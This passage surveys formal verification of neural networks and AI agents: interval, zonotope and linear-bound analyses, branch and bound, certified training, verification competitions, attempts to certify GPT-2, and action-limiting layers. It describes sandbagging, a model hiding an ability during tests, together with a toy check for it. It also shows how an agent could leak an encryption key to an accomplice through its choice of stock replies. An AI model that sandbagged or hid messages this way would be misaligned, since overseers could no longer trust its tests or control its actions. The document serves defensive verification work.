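The lower bound in the third case could be any line through the origin with a slope from 0 to 1, because all of these lines lie on or below the ReLU. The choice of slope can affect the result. If the analyzer used 0 as the lower bound for ReLU(x) but −x for ReLU(−x), the lower bound for *y* would be −x, which can be as low as −1. Gu, Singh and Singh (2025) point out in *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* that there is generally no single best sound transfer function. A verifier can search for a good slope without risking soundness, because every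 slope in this range is valid. Gu and colleagues also had language models propose rules for activation functions that lacked one, and accepted a rule only after a solver had proved it sound for all inputs.

DeepPoly computes numerical bounds for a neuron by working backwards from the neuron's weighted sum. It replaces each term with that term's linear bound from the layer before, choosing the upper or lower bound by the sign of the coefficient. It repeats this until only the network's inputs remain, then substitutes their ranges. This lets terms such as *x* and −*x* cancel before any numbers go in. DeepPoly must work back through all the earlier layers for each layer, so the running time grows with the square of the number of layers. An analyzer can stop partway back and substitute numbers early, which is faster but less precise.

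A neuron from a small network in Kwiatkowska and Zhang's survey shows how the methods differ. It computes

> w = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + 3 ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

where both inputs lie in [−1, 1].

| Method | What it stores for each neuron | Cost | Range for *y* | Range for *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | two numbers | about two runs of the network | [0, 2] | [0, 8] |
| Zonotopes | a constant and multiples of shared variables | one more variable for each unstable neuron | [0, 1] | [−3, 7] |
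| Linear bounds | two linear bounds and two numbers | grows with the square of the number of layers | [0, 1] | [0, 7] |
| True range | | | [0, 1] | [0, 6] |

The zonotope's lower bound for *w* is looser than the interval bound, because the zonotope's band includes values below 0, which a ReLU never outputs. A checker can run both analyses and keep the tighter bound at each end. None of the methods gives the true maximum of 6.

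### Branch and bound

Dividing the problem into cases also improves precision. If we split the range of *x* at 0, intervals are enough to solve the first example. When *x* is in [0, 1], ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1] and ReLU(−x) is 0, so *y* lies in [0, 1]. The same bound holds on [−1, 0] by symmetry. The location of the split matters because splitting at ½ would leave a piece from −1 to ½, on which intervals still allow *y* to reach 1.5.

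*Branch and bound* automates this:

1. Bound the output over the whole input set. If the bounds satisfy the specification, accept.
2. If they don't, look for an actual input that violates the specification. If there is one, refuse.
3. Otherwise, split the problem into two and apply the procedure to each part.

The verifier can split the range of an input, as above, or split on an unstable neuron by treating positive and negative values of the neuron's input as separate cases. In each case the ReLU is linear, so it needs no relaxation. Once every neuron is stable, the network is linear on that piece, and a linear programming solver can find the exact bounds. Branch and bound on neurons is therefore complete given enough time, but *k* unstable neurons can lead to 2ᵏ pieces.

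The choice of which neuron to split can determine whether the verifier proves the specification. Suppose *w* must not exceed 6.5. Linear bounds alone give an upper bound of 7. Splitting on the sign of x₁ + x₂ lowers the bound to 6 in both cases, which proves the specification. Splitting on the sign of x₁ − x₂ leaves the bound at 7 in one case, even though this neuron has three times the weight in the sum. The verifier can use the counterexample-guided branching described earlier to choose a neuron.

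An older exact method gives the whole problem to a solver for *mixed-integer programs*, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable neuron gets a variable δ that is 0 or 1. If the neuron's input *x* lies in [−1, 1] and its output is *r*, the constraints are

> r ≥ 0, r ≥ x, r ≤ δ, r ≤ x + 1 − δ.

These constraints force *r* to be 0 when δ = 0 and to equal *x* when δ = 1. If the solver lets δ take any value from 0 to 1, adding the last two constraints gives 2r ≤ x + 1, which is the upper bound that DeepPoly uses. The relaxation drops the requirement that each neuron be on one side of the branch or the other.

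### Why exact verification is hard

Finding an input that makes a ReLU network violate a specification is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. The problem is this hard because networks can encode logic. If *X* and *Y* are each 0 or 1, then ReLU(*X* + *Y* − 1) computes "*X* and *Y*", and 1 − *X* computes "not *X*". With extra steps to handle inputs between 0 and 1, you can build a network that reaches a certain output exactly when a logical formula has a solution. Proving that the network never reaches that output then means proving that the formula has no solution.

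Bounding a network's outputs remains hard even when a small error is allowed. Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, considered networks whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, and asked how hard it is to estimate the true minimum and maximum. With an allowed error of ½, an analyzer can return ½ for both without examining the network. For any smaller allowed error, the problem is at least as hard as an NP-complete one. Unless NP-complete problems can be solved quickly, every fast and sound method must therefore give nearly worthless bounds on some networks. Like the other worst-case results, this doesn't establish how often a predecessor would encounter such a network.

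### The single-neuron barrier

The methods so far relax each ReLU separately, which limits how tight their bounds can be. For an input in [−1, 1], the tightest convex region containing the graph of ReLU is the triangle with corners at (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1). (A region is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points.) The zonotope band and the region between DeepPoly's two lines both contain this triangle.

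In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested whether better relaxations of this kind would be enough. They used the triangle for every neuron and solved the resulting linear programs exactly, which took more than 22 years of processor time in total. The table gives some of their results on handwritten digits for two networks, each with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. One network was trained on attacks on its training images, and the other was trained to be easy to verify. Each figure after the first row concerns the share of test images that the network gets wrong, or could get wrong if every pixel may change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

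| | Trained on attacks | Trained to be verifiable |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on unaltered images | 3.33% | 4.09% |
| Errors found by an attack program | 15.86% | 13.39% |
| Exact verifier with a one-hour limit | between 16.25% and 34.37% | 14.45% |
| Upper bound from triangles | 61.59% | 17.24% |
| Upper bound from a faster relaxation | 71.34% | 18.32% |

For the network trained on attacks, the triangles improved on the faster method by about ten percentage points. But the exact verifier proved that at most 34.37% of the images were actually vulnerable, so the triangles still raised false alarms on at least 27% of the images. No improvement to DeepPoly could have avoided those alarms while it still approximated one neuron at a time.

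The maximum of two numbers shows where the precision goes. A network can compute it as

> max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The maximum of two inputs x₁ and x₂ equals x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). If both inputs lie in [0, 1], the input of the ReLU lies in [−1, 1], so the triangle relaxation allows the ReLU to output up to (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. The upper bound for the sum is then (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which is 1.5 when both inputs are 1, although the true maximum is 1. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) prove in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that no finite ReLU network that computes the maximum of two numbers has exact triangle bounds on every box of inputs. Rewriting the network therefore cannot fully remove this error.

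An analysis that considers the ReLU together with x₂ gives a tighter bound. Since x₁ is at most 1, the ReLU outputs at most 1 − x₂, and adding x₂ gives an upper bound of exactly 1. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) uses this example to show how *multi-neuron* relaxations get past the barrier. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past it with a tighter relaxation of individual neurons, without considering interactions between them.

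Mao and colleagues also found a barrier that applies to convex relaxations in general. Suppose the early layers of a network produce a pair (u, v) that can be (2, 0) or (0, 2) but never (1, 1). Any convex region that contains the first two points also contains the third, which lies halfway between them. If the later layers compute |u − 1| + |v − 1|, the relaxation must include 0 as a possible output, although the true minimum in their example is 1. Larger weights in the last layer can make this error arbitrarily large.

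Relaxing several layers together removes this barrier only if the relaxation covers the whole network at once. If it covers any smaller fixed fraction of the layers, adding enough layers that pass their inputs on unchanged will keep the two parts of the example from being analyzed together. A complete verifier therefore has to combine relaxation with another method, such as branch and bound. With the best multi-neuron relaxation of each layer, branch and bound never needs more pieces in the worst case than with a single-neuron relaxation, and it sometimes needs exponentially fewer. But each piece takes longer to analyze, so the total time may not fall.

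As with the spending program, changing how a network is written can make its output easier to bound. Mao and colleagues show that, for any given input set, every network has an equivalent that can be bounded exactly. Their construction adds layers that clip the output at its true minimum and maximum. In the first example, replacing *y* with 1 − ReLU(1 − y) leaves its value unchanged but lets even intervals prove that it is at most 1. This works like the `min` that never takes effect. The construction requires knowing the true maximum, and finding that was the original problem. But designers who only want to enforce a limit can clip the output there, whether or not the network would ever exceed it.

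### What intervals can certify in principle

Intervals fail on *y* as written, but a different network might compute the same function with tighter interval bounds. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that, for any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function with interval bounds that are within that tolerance of the function's true range on every box of inputs. They cut the function's range into thin horizontal slices and give each slice a subnetwork whose interval bounds never exceed the slice's height. For any box, at most four slices add to the error. Wang and colleagues extended the theorem to most other common activation functions.

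No network that computes the absolute value has exact interval bounds on every input interval. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021), Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved that if a network with one input gives the same output at two points, then the interval bounds for some smaller interval strictly between them include that output, whether or not the network produces it there. The absolute value is 1 at both −1 and 1, so any network that computes it gets an upper bound of at least 1 on some interval strictly between those points, where the true maximum is lower. Mirman and colleagues also apply the theorem to classifying three points on a line, with a negative label at −2, a positive label at 0 and a negative label at 2. Suppose a network gives the correct label to every input less than 1 away from one of these points. Its output must change sign at −1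 and 1, so it is 0 at both. By the theorem, the interval bounds for some smaller interval strictly between −1 and 1 include 0, so the analysis cannot prove that the output is positive there, although it is.

Mirman and colleagues cite this as one reason interval methods have performed poorly in practice. But the result depends on certifying all the way to the halfway points. If we require only a distance of 0.99 on either side of each label, the approximation theorem guarantees a network that intervals can certify. The limit is stricter for networks with one hidden layer. When labels alternate every two units, intervals cannot certify nine points on any such network, even to a distance of ½.

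Finding the right network is probably the larger problem. The known constructions grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Wang and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions about computational hardness, no efficient general construction exists, even if the designers start with a network that is already robust.

### Certified training

Designers can also train a network to be easier to verify. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on each example. *Certified training* puts a box around each example, computes bounds on the network's output over that box, and adjusts the weights to reduce the worst error those bounds allow. The network therefore learns to do its task in a way that the analyzer can bound more tightly.

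In the results for handwritten digits, the triangle bound was within three percentage points of the exact answer for the network trained to be verifiable, and the faster relaxation was within four. Changing the network made far more difference than improving the relaxation.

The best results have come from training with intervals, even though they are the least precise method. Baader, Müller and colleagues report that every leading method in 2023 was based on them. Tighter relaxations make optimization harder. Earlier work found that effective training needs a worst-case error that is continuous and not too sensitive to the weights, and that only interval bounds provide both. Multi-neuron relaxations might produce better networks because they can represent more functions exactly, but Mao and colleagues leave practical training methods to future work.

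Certified training reduces accuracy, and the reduction is greater when the network must withstand larger changes to its input. In Salman and colleagues' experiments, the small digit network misclassified 2% of unaltered images after ordinary training. After certified training, it misclassified 4% when the training allowed pixel changes of up to 0.1, 16% for up to 0.2, and 39% for up to 0.3.

The loss of accuracy is also large on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten categories. In 2018, the best certified network for pixel changes of up to 8/255 classified 49.49% of images correctly and was provably robust on 32.04%, while ordinary networks exceeded 95% accuracy. In 2021, Mirman and colleagues put the best certified figure at 60.5%. The two certified figures don't establish a trend, because the result depends heavily on how large a change the test allows. In 2023, Baader,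 Müller and colleagues still described the accuracy gap as wide and poorly understood.

False alarms explain only part of that gap. When the best certified figure was 32%, the most robust networks withstood known attacks on only a little over half of the images. Small changes caused mistakes on many of the others, so a sound checker could not have certified those images.

A predecessor should therefore use certified training only for properties that simpler methods cannot enforce. Clipping the planner's output keeps each purchase at or below $10, and it does not reduce accuracy if the planner had no good reason to spend more. But no fixed limit on the output can make a network give the same label to two nearly identical photographs, because the right label depends on what the photographs show.

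## How far the methods reach on large models

Developers of neural network verifiers compete every year on standard problems, using hardware of equal cost. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the latest contest in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each query consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A tool settles a query by proving the specification or finding an input that violates it.

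The main track had 3,373 queries about 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It settled 94% of the queries, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table gives its results on six of the 24 problem sets.

| Problem set | Parameters per network | Queries | Time limit per query | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
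| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 |
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 |
| Traffic signs, binary weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 |
| VGG-16 photographs | 138 million | 18 | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 |

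The collision-avoidance networks show how much the tools have improved. In the 2019 experiments of Elboher and colleagues, the Marabou verifier alone could not solve 55 of 90 queries about these networks within 20 hours each. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 queries within two minutes each. The field is also growing. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted eight teams and 16 problem sets in the main track. A year later there were eleven teams and 24 sets.

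The overall figure of 94% is hard to interpret because it depends on which problems people submit. Almost a third of the queries concerned the tiny sentence classifiers, but for some of the image sets the designers removed queries that a simple method could already verify.

Size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16, an image classifier, was the largest network in the contest, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 queries about it, which ranged from letting a single pixel vary to letting all 150,528 pixel values vary. But the same tool settled only 123 of 200 queries about vision transformers with roughly a two-thousandth as many parameters. These transformers classify images using the same basic design as language models, but have only two or three layers. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 queries. However, the designers had left out nearly every query with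 a known counterexample, so this set was unlikely to expose a tool that reports false proofs. ACT also lost points for ten wrong or unsupported answers on other sets.

Current language models are far larger. Moonshot's open model Kimi K2, released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, which is 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and 13 million times as many as the larger of the contest's transformers.

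### Why transformers are harder to bound

In the networks discussed so far, each layer multiplies uncertain values by fixed weights, which linear bounds handle exactly. A transformer also multiplies uncertain values by each other. Its *attention* layers compute two vectors for each token (a word or part of a word), a query and a key, which both depend on the input. The network scores how relevant one token is to another by multiplying one token's query by the other's key.

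Suppose the query and the key are both a single number *x* in [−1, 1]. The score, *x*², lies in [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1] because it allows one factor to be 1 while the other is −1. The standard linear bounds for a product are no tighter.

A function called *softmax* then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, so every weight depends on every score. Suppose an analyzer computes that the first of three weights is at least 0.45, the second is at most 0.5 and the third is at least 0.2. Because the weights add up to 1, the second is at most 1 − 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.35, so it must be smaller than the first. An analyzer that doesn't track the sum cannot rule out that the second token gets more attention than the first. The network next multiplies the weights by a third set of vectors, which introduces another product of uncertain quantities.

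*Layer normalization* subtracts the mean of each token's values and divides by their standard deviation, so each new value depends on all the old ones. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* that this limits how large a normalized value can be, whatever the input. With 768 values per token, as in the language model GPT-2 small, the limit is √767, or about 28. A typical normalized value is around 1, so the limit is sound but very loose. The designers of the contest's transformers avoided the problem by using batch normalization instead, which after training only scales and shifts each value by constants.

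Looseness also compounds with depth, as in other networks. If every layer doubled the width of the ranges, they would be 4,096 times as wide after 12 layers. Zhang and colleagues passed their sets from layer to layer through a four-layer toy transformer and could certify nothing in the last two layers.

Generating text requires a loop, which ordinary networks lack. A language model produces one token, adds it to the text and runs again. If the analysis leaves two tokens possible at each step, there are about a million possible continuations after 20 steps. Merging them into one description would also include texts that the model never writes.

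Random sampling makes prohibitions even harder to guarantee. A language model uses softmax to assign probabilities to the possible next tokens, which never makes any of them exactly zero. A model that samples from all these probabilities can therefore produce any text, though most texts are extremely unlikely. An absolute prohibition on some text can hold only if another component enforces it, such as an output filter or a rule that always picks the most likely token.

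### Certificates for language models

Zhang and colleagues tried to certify the next token that GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, would choose. They let the vectors for all the input tokens vary slightly and asked whether the most likely next token could change. Their method keeps the products in attention as polynomials, so it can use facts such as *x*² never being negative, and it keeps the requirement that attention weights add up to 1. To avoid a buildup of error between layers, it replaces the whole stack of layers with a linear function that is accurate near the original input, plus an allowance for the error.

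The method certified the choice for 45 of 50 texts against the 20 most likely candidates, and for 20 of 50 against the full vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. It took about 18 seconds per text.

The certified sets are very small. The largest variation the researchers allowed was, by their calibration, about 7% of the change needed to turn one token into its nearest neighbor. The certificate therefore covers no other text, not even the same prompt with one word changed.

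The allowance for error is also a weak point. Zhang and colleagues derived a provable bound on it, but used a tighter estimate based on samples and multiplied it by two for safety. They describe all their results as sound, and an attack on 450 certified and uncertified cases found no counterexample. But samples can miss the worst case, so a checker that relied on this estimate could wrongly accept a successor.

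The first-layer results do not use the estimate. They concern whether each token would keep giving the most attention to the same token.

| Model and layer | Allowed variation | Certified | Most that could be true, given known attacks | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | 5 seconds |
| GPT-2 small, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | 22 seconds |
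| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | 45 minutes |

The first-layer bounds are close to the best possible. One layer later, what the method can prove falls at least 30 percentage points short of what may be true. GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters, is less than three times the size of GPT-2 small, but each text took over 100 times as long. The gap was also larger, even though the allowed variation was half as large.

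Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, considered changes that people might actually make to a text, such as replacing words with synonyms. They studied simpler networks trained to imitate one part of a language model, because the features active in these stand-ins are easier to interpret. A verifier bounded how far each stand-in could depart from the part of GPT-2 it imitates. The method also worked on stand-ins for parts of Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion parameters.

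These bounds cover one layer at a time. Ladner and Althoff built each layer's input set from sample paraphrases run through the model, because verifiers could not yet propagate a set through all the earlier layers. A paraphrase outside the sample might therefore produce values outside a layer's input set. To close this gap, they would have to show that everything one layer can output fits inside the set assumed for the next. For the GPT-2 layer they examined, the assumed set was still about five times too small.

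Better verifiers would still not certify that every paraphrase leaves the next token unchanged, because that claim is sometimes false. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next token in 21% of cases.

The contest's sentence classifiers handle text more modestly. A language model turns a sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network uses them to decide, for example, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The designers generated many paraphrases of a sentence, drew a box around the resulting points and asked for a proof that the network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. Such a proof covers infinitely many points, including all the generated paraphrases, but it does not cover the language model, which might place some other paraphrase outside the box.

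### Statistical guarantees and fixed prompts

Sampling works on models of any size, but its guarantees are probabilistic. If a successor passes 3,000 tests on inputs drawn at random from those it will receive in use, we can say with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than about one input in a thousand. That still allows hundreds of failures in a million uses. The bound also stops applying if the inputs change or if the successor behaves differently during tests. Ladner and colleagues report that two of the contest's tools, NNV and n2v, include a similar statistical method. NNV's developers recommend it for larger networks but acknowledge that it gives only probabilistic guarantees.

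A program can bound the probability of an output for a single fixed prompt without sampling. The model computes the probability of each next token, so the program can follow the most likely continuations and multiply the probabilities along each path. Suppose the explored continuations have a total probability of 95%, and the ones containing a forbidden phrase have a total probability of 1%. The unexplored 5% may or may not contain the phrase, so the phrase's true probability is between 1% and 6%. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies model checking, a systematic search through a system's possible states, to generated text. PCTL is a logic for claims such as "the probability of ever reaching this state is below 1%."

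The search has to be selective, because ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 allow about 10⁴⁷ continuations. It also has to run the model at every step and start again for every prompt, so it is closer to very thorough testing than to an over-approximation, which would cover a whole set of prompts at once.

### Shorter proofs from understanding the mechanism

A verifier normally treats a network's weights as arbitrary numbers. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out the algorithm that the weights implement, and knowing that algorithm may let researchers prove more with less computation. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*.

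Researchers trained small transformers to output the largest number in a list, and proved lower bounds on the share of all possible lists that each transformer gets right. The most direct proof runs the transformer on every list. This gives the exact accuracy, but four positions with 64 possible numbers each already make about 17 million lists, and every further position multiplies the total by 64.

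The transformers solve the task by giving larger numbers more attention and copying the number that gets the most. A proof can check these two steps separately, then group all lists with the same largest number and assume the worst case for the other numbers. This leaves far fewer cases to check, but the assumed worst case may never occur, so the proven accuracy is lower than the true accuracy.

Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on 151 transformers. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model's mechanism, and more faithful accounts of it led to tighter bounds. The main difficulty was the small errors, with no recognizable structure, that remain when a proof replaces part of a network with a simple description. In practice these errors mostly cancel, but a short proof cannot check this and has to assume they add up. The problem probably gets worse in larger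 models, which have many more parts to approximate.

Zhang and colleagues call this the closest earlier attempt to their own, but note that it relied on rules written by hand for one small task. A predecessor faces another limitation, because a lower bound on accuracy permits some failures and so cannot show that a successor never breaks a prohibition.

Ladner and Althoff added a training penalty on the difference that the verifier could not rule out between one layer of GPT-2 and its stand-in, which reduced that difference by about 90%. Even so, they could prove for only two or three of the 20 most active features that paraphrasing would leave them in the top 20.

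### A check for hidden ability

Some checks on toy networks address AI safety more directly. Samuel Gélineau, a programmer who blogs as gelisam, describes two of them in *AI Safety via Static Analysis* (2026). Both use interval analysis and run in time proportional to the number of weights.

In the first case, a trained network gives the right answer on almost every point of a grid of inputs, and retraining changes where the few mistakes fall. The specification is that the top row contains no mistakes. Finding all the mistakes could take exponential time, but the verifier only has to bound the network's output over the top row. Because mistakes are rare, testing could easily miss one in that row.

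The second concerns *sandbagging*, in which a model hides an ability during tests and uses it later. The toy network adds numbers. In the grid, each row is a context, either a test or real use, and each column is a sum. Gélineau counts a network as sandbagging if it performs badly in tests but has some row with no mistakes, so showing that every row contains at least one mistake is enough to rule out sandbagging.

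That mistake could be in a different column in each row, which is hard to check with intervals. The verifier therefore looks for one column where every answer is wrong. If it finds one, every row contains a mistake and the network passes. For example, if the network gets 7 + 5 wrong in every context, it has no perfect row. A network with its mistakes scattered across columns would fail this check even if it had no perfect row.

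The check is sound for this definition, but the definition is narrow. Suppose a network gets half its sums wrong in tests, including 7 + 5 every time, but gets only 7 + 5 wrong in real use. It passes, despite hiding much of its ability. The check also requires the right answer to every sum and a complete list of contexts. These are easy to supply for addition, but probably impossible for an ability such as persuading people.

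Gélineau found that retraining until the verifier accepted did not work in practice, and had to change the training method. Attention layers also made the computed ranges too wide to be useful, so these demonstrations do not carry over to language models as they stand.

### What better engineering could fix

Some of the obstacles are programming problems. A new verifier needs transfer functions for every operation in a network and fast code that applies them to whole layers. Singh and colleagues automated the writing of the layer code with a program that translates rules for single neurons into code for entire layers. The program produced the first working versions of four methods. One of them matched DeepPoly's precision on all 32 test networks and ran at least as fast on half of them.

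Language models can now do much of the work of building a verifier. Vibecheck's developers created it in two months with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, and it came second in the 2026 contest, settling 3,108 queries. Zhang and colleagues expect to narrow their gap on GPT-2 without new theory. For GPT-2 medium, their linear approximation kept only 1.6% of its terms, and keeping more would tighten the bounds but require more computation.

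Faster code helps much less in the worst cases. Each unstable neuron can double the number of possibilities to check, so a computer a thousand times as fast may handle only about ten more unstable neurons. More computing power also cannot make a fragile model robust.

Designers may get further by choosing an architecture that is easier to verify. Ladner and Althoff recommend designing language models with verification in mind, and the contest's two transformers are an early example. Their designers replaced layer normalization, made the networks shallow, and trained them to resist small changes to the image. The networks classify 60% and 62% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, while ordinary networks exceed 95%. Their small size probably explains part of the difference, so it isn't clear how much accuracy a large model built this way would lose.

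## From bounds on outputs to bounds on conduct

The same steering command that keeps a car on a dry road can send it off an icy one. A bound on a controller's outputs therefore doesn't bound what happens in the world. To prove that the car stays on the road, a checker also needs a model of how the car responds to steering on that road's surface. The checker has to follow the consequences over time, because each action changes the controller's next input.

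### Feeding the outputs back

*Closed-loop verification* passes sets around the loop between a controller and its environment:

1. Start with a set that contains every state the world may be in.
2. Bound the controller's outputs over that set. If the controller is a neural network, any of the sound methods for bounding networks will do.
3. Use a model of the environment to compute a set that contains every possible next state, allowing for disturbances such as wind.
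4. Take this as the new starting set and repeat.

If no set in the sequence contains a forbidden state, the system is safe for every step the checker has computed, provided the model covers everything the environment can do.

Consider a drone that tries to hover over a marker. It is *x* meters to the right of the marker, or to the left if *x* is negative. Each second, a neural network chooses a shift *u*, and the wind adds a shift *w* of up to 0.05 meters in either direction:

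> next x = x + u + w

A verifier has proved that *u* is always within 0.1 of −x/2, so the network cancels about half of any deviation. The drone starts within 1 meter of the marker. The table shows how far away it could be according to two analyses, one that keeps separate ranges for *x* and *u* and one that keeps the linear relation between them.

| Seconds | Separate ranges | Linear relation |
|---|---|---|
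| 0 | 1 m | 1 m |
| 1 | 1.65 m | 0.65 m |
| 2 | 2.63 m | 0.48 m |
| 3 | 4.09 m | 0.39 m |
| 10 | 74.7 m | 0.30 m |

All the growth in the middle column comes from the analysis. Because it uses separate ranges, it allows for the network pushing the drone right when the drone is already too far right, which the real network never does. Rewriting the spending program lost a relation in the same way, but there the damage stopped at $110. Here each round starts from the previous round's inflated range, so the bound grows by more than half every second.

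The linear relation also gives a guarantee with no time limit. If the drone starts within 1 meter of the marker, it is within 0.65 meters after one second. The interval [−1, 1] therefore passes the test that [0, 100] passed for the spending program, so the drone never strays more than a meter from the marker.

More precise analysis cannot remove growth in uncertainty that comes from the system itself. If small differences in a system's state double every second, an uncertainty of one millimeter exceeds a meter after ten seconds, even if the calculation is exact.

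### Neural abstractions

The drone moves in one-second jumps according to a simple rule, but physical systems usually change continuously. Their equations may also contain roots or exponentials that make sets hard to propagate. *Neural Abstractions* (Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe, 2023) replaces such equations with a small ReLU network plus an allowance for its error. This network approximates the physics and is separate from the system under test.

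Let f(x) be the rate at which a system in state *x* changes, and suppose disturbances can alter this rate by up to δ. A network N is a *neural abstraction* with error bound ε if, for every state in the region of interest,

> ‖f(x) − N(x)‖ ≤ ε − δ.

The checker then analyzes a stand-in system that may change at any rate within ε of N(x). The true rate is within δ of f(x), and f(x) is within ε − δ of N(x), so the true rate is always allowed. Every path of the original system is therefore also a path of the stand-in, which makes the stand-in a sound over-approximation.

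Abate and colleagues find the network by alternating between training and proof. They train the network on sample states, and a solver then searches the whole region for a state where the error is too large. If it finds one, they add that state and some nearby states to the samples and train again. If it proves there is none, the error bound holds throughout the region. This resembles CEGAR, except that a counterexample adds training data instead of splitting a piece of the diagram.

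The stand-in is easier to analyze because a ReLU network divides the region into polyhedra, each with its own linear rule, and efficient tools exist for such systems. A network with 28 hidden neurons has about 270 million possible combinations of branches, but only 12 occurred in the experiment with a network of that size.

Abate and colleagues compared their method with Flow\*, an established tool that approximates a system's motion with polynomials over short time steps. The task was to prove that each system avoids a set of bad states up to a time limit expressed in the model's own units.

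| Model | Time limit | Flow\* | Neural abstraction | Linear regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 1.5 | proved in 1.3 seconds | proved in 215 seconds | 8 |
| Steam governor | 2.0 | proved in 62 seconds | proved in 219 seconds | 29 |
| Exponential | 1.0 | error blew up | proved in 308 seconds | 12 |
| Water tank | 2.0 | no result | proved in 49 seconds | 6 |
| Non-Lipschitz 1 | 1.4 | no result | proved in 19 seconds | 12 |
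| Non-Lipschitz 2 | 1.5 | no result | proved in 59 seconds | 32 |

On the exponential model, Flow\* used steps of 0.05, so its error became unmanageable in fewer than 20 steps. In the two non-Lipschitz models, the rate of change can become infinitely steep, so a method based on derivatives fails. A neural abstraction needs only the rates themselves. However, Flow\* was much faster on the two models it could handle.

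These systems are very small. The jet engine model has two variables, and the largest model in the field's annual competition had seven when Abate and colleagues wrote. Abate and colleagues name scalability as their main limitation, because certifying the error bound is NP-hard and tools for piecewise linear systems work poorly when there are many regions. None of the models contains a neural controller, which would also require bounding the controller's network at every control step.

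The theorem connects the stand-in with the equations, but engineers have to establish by measurement that the equations describe a real jet engine.

### Limiting which outputs take effect

The drone's network outputs a single number, and a short equation describes that number's effect. A general-purpose agent outputs text. A language model that samples freely can produce any string, so a sound bound on its outputs excludes almost nothing. Some of those strings could be bank transfers, emails or programs.

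The useful bound therefore has to come from the layer that turns the model's text into actions. The clamp and the test in the spending program are a small example. For an agent with wider powers, the layer would read each proposed action in a fixed format and carry it out only if it satisfied a rule. Designers would then need to prove that the layer applies the rule correctly, that the agent has no other way to act, and that the agent cannot alter the layer. If they can prove all three, they can bound the agent's conduct without analyzing the model, as they could with the planner.

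What the layer can enforce depends on what it can keep track of:

| Rule | What the layer must know |
|---|---|
| Never delete a record | nothing, if it offers no command for deletion |
| Email only approved addresses | the list of addresses |
| Send at most 20 messages an hour | when it sent the recent messages |
| Send nothing outside the company after opening a confidential file | which files the agent has opened |
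| Never mislead a customer | what a message means, what is true and what the customer will infer |

The first four rules can be implemented with ordinary programming. The last rule can't be stated exactly in a form that a small program could check, and a layer that consulted a second language model about it would be hard to verify for the same reasons as the agent.

Even if the layer perfectly enforces a rule limiting an agent's messages, the rule may allow more than its designers intended, because it doesn't limit everything the agent can accomplish with those messages. Suppose an agent can answer customers only with one of eight stock replies. Each choice carries three bits of information, so with 86 replies the agent could pass a 256-bit encryption key to an accomplice who knows the code.

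The layer also needs a safe fallback for when it blocks an action. Skipping a purchase is usually harmless, but an aircraft in flight cannot do nothing. Its layer would need a backup controller, and somebody would have to verify that too.

### What it now costs to verify such code

Verifying even a small program has historically been a major project. The seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years to verify, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). A kernel controls which programs can use which parts of the machine, so seL4 is a limiting layer.

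In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. They started from existing *fuzz tests*, small programs that feed a library many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes how they automatically converted these tests into formal specifications. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 MB causes a failure.

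The proofs run to about 180 million lines. A compiled program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction. Because a program checks the proofs, their length matters less than it would if people had to read them. While building the proofs, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

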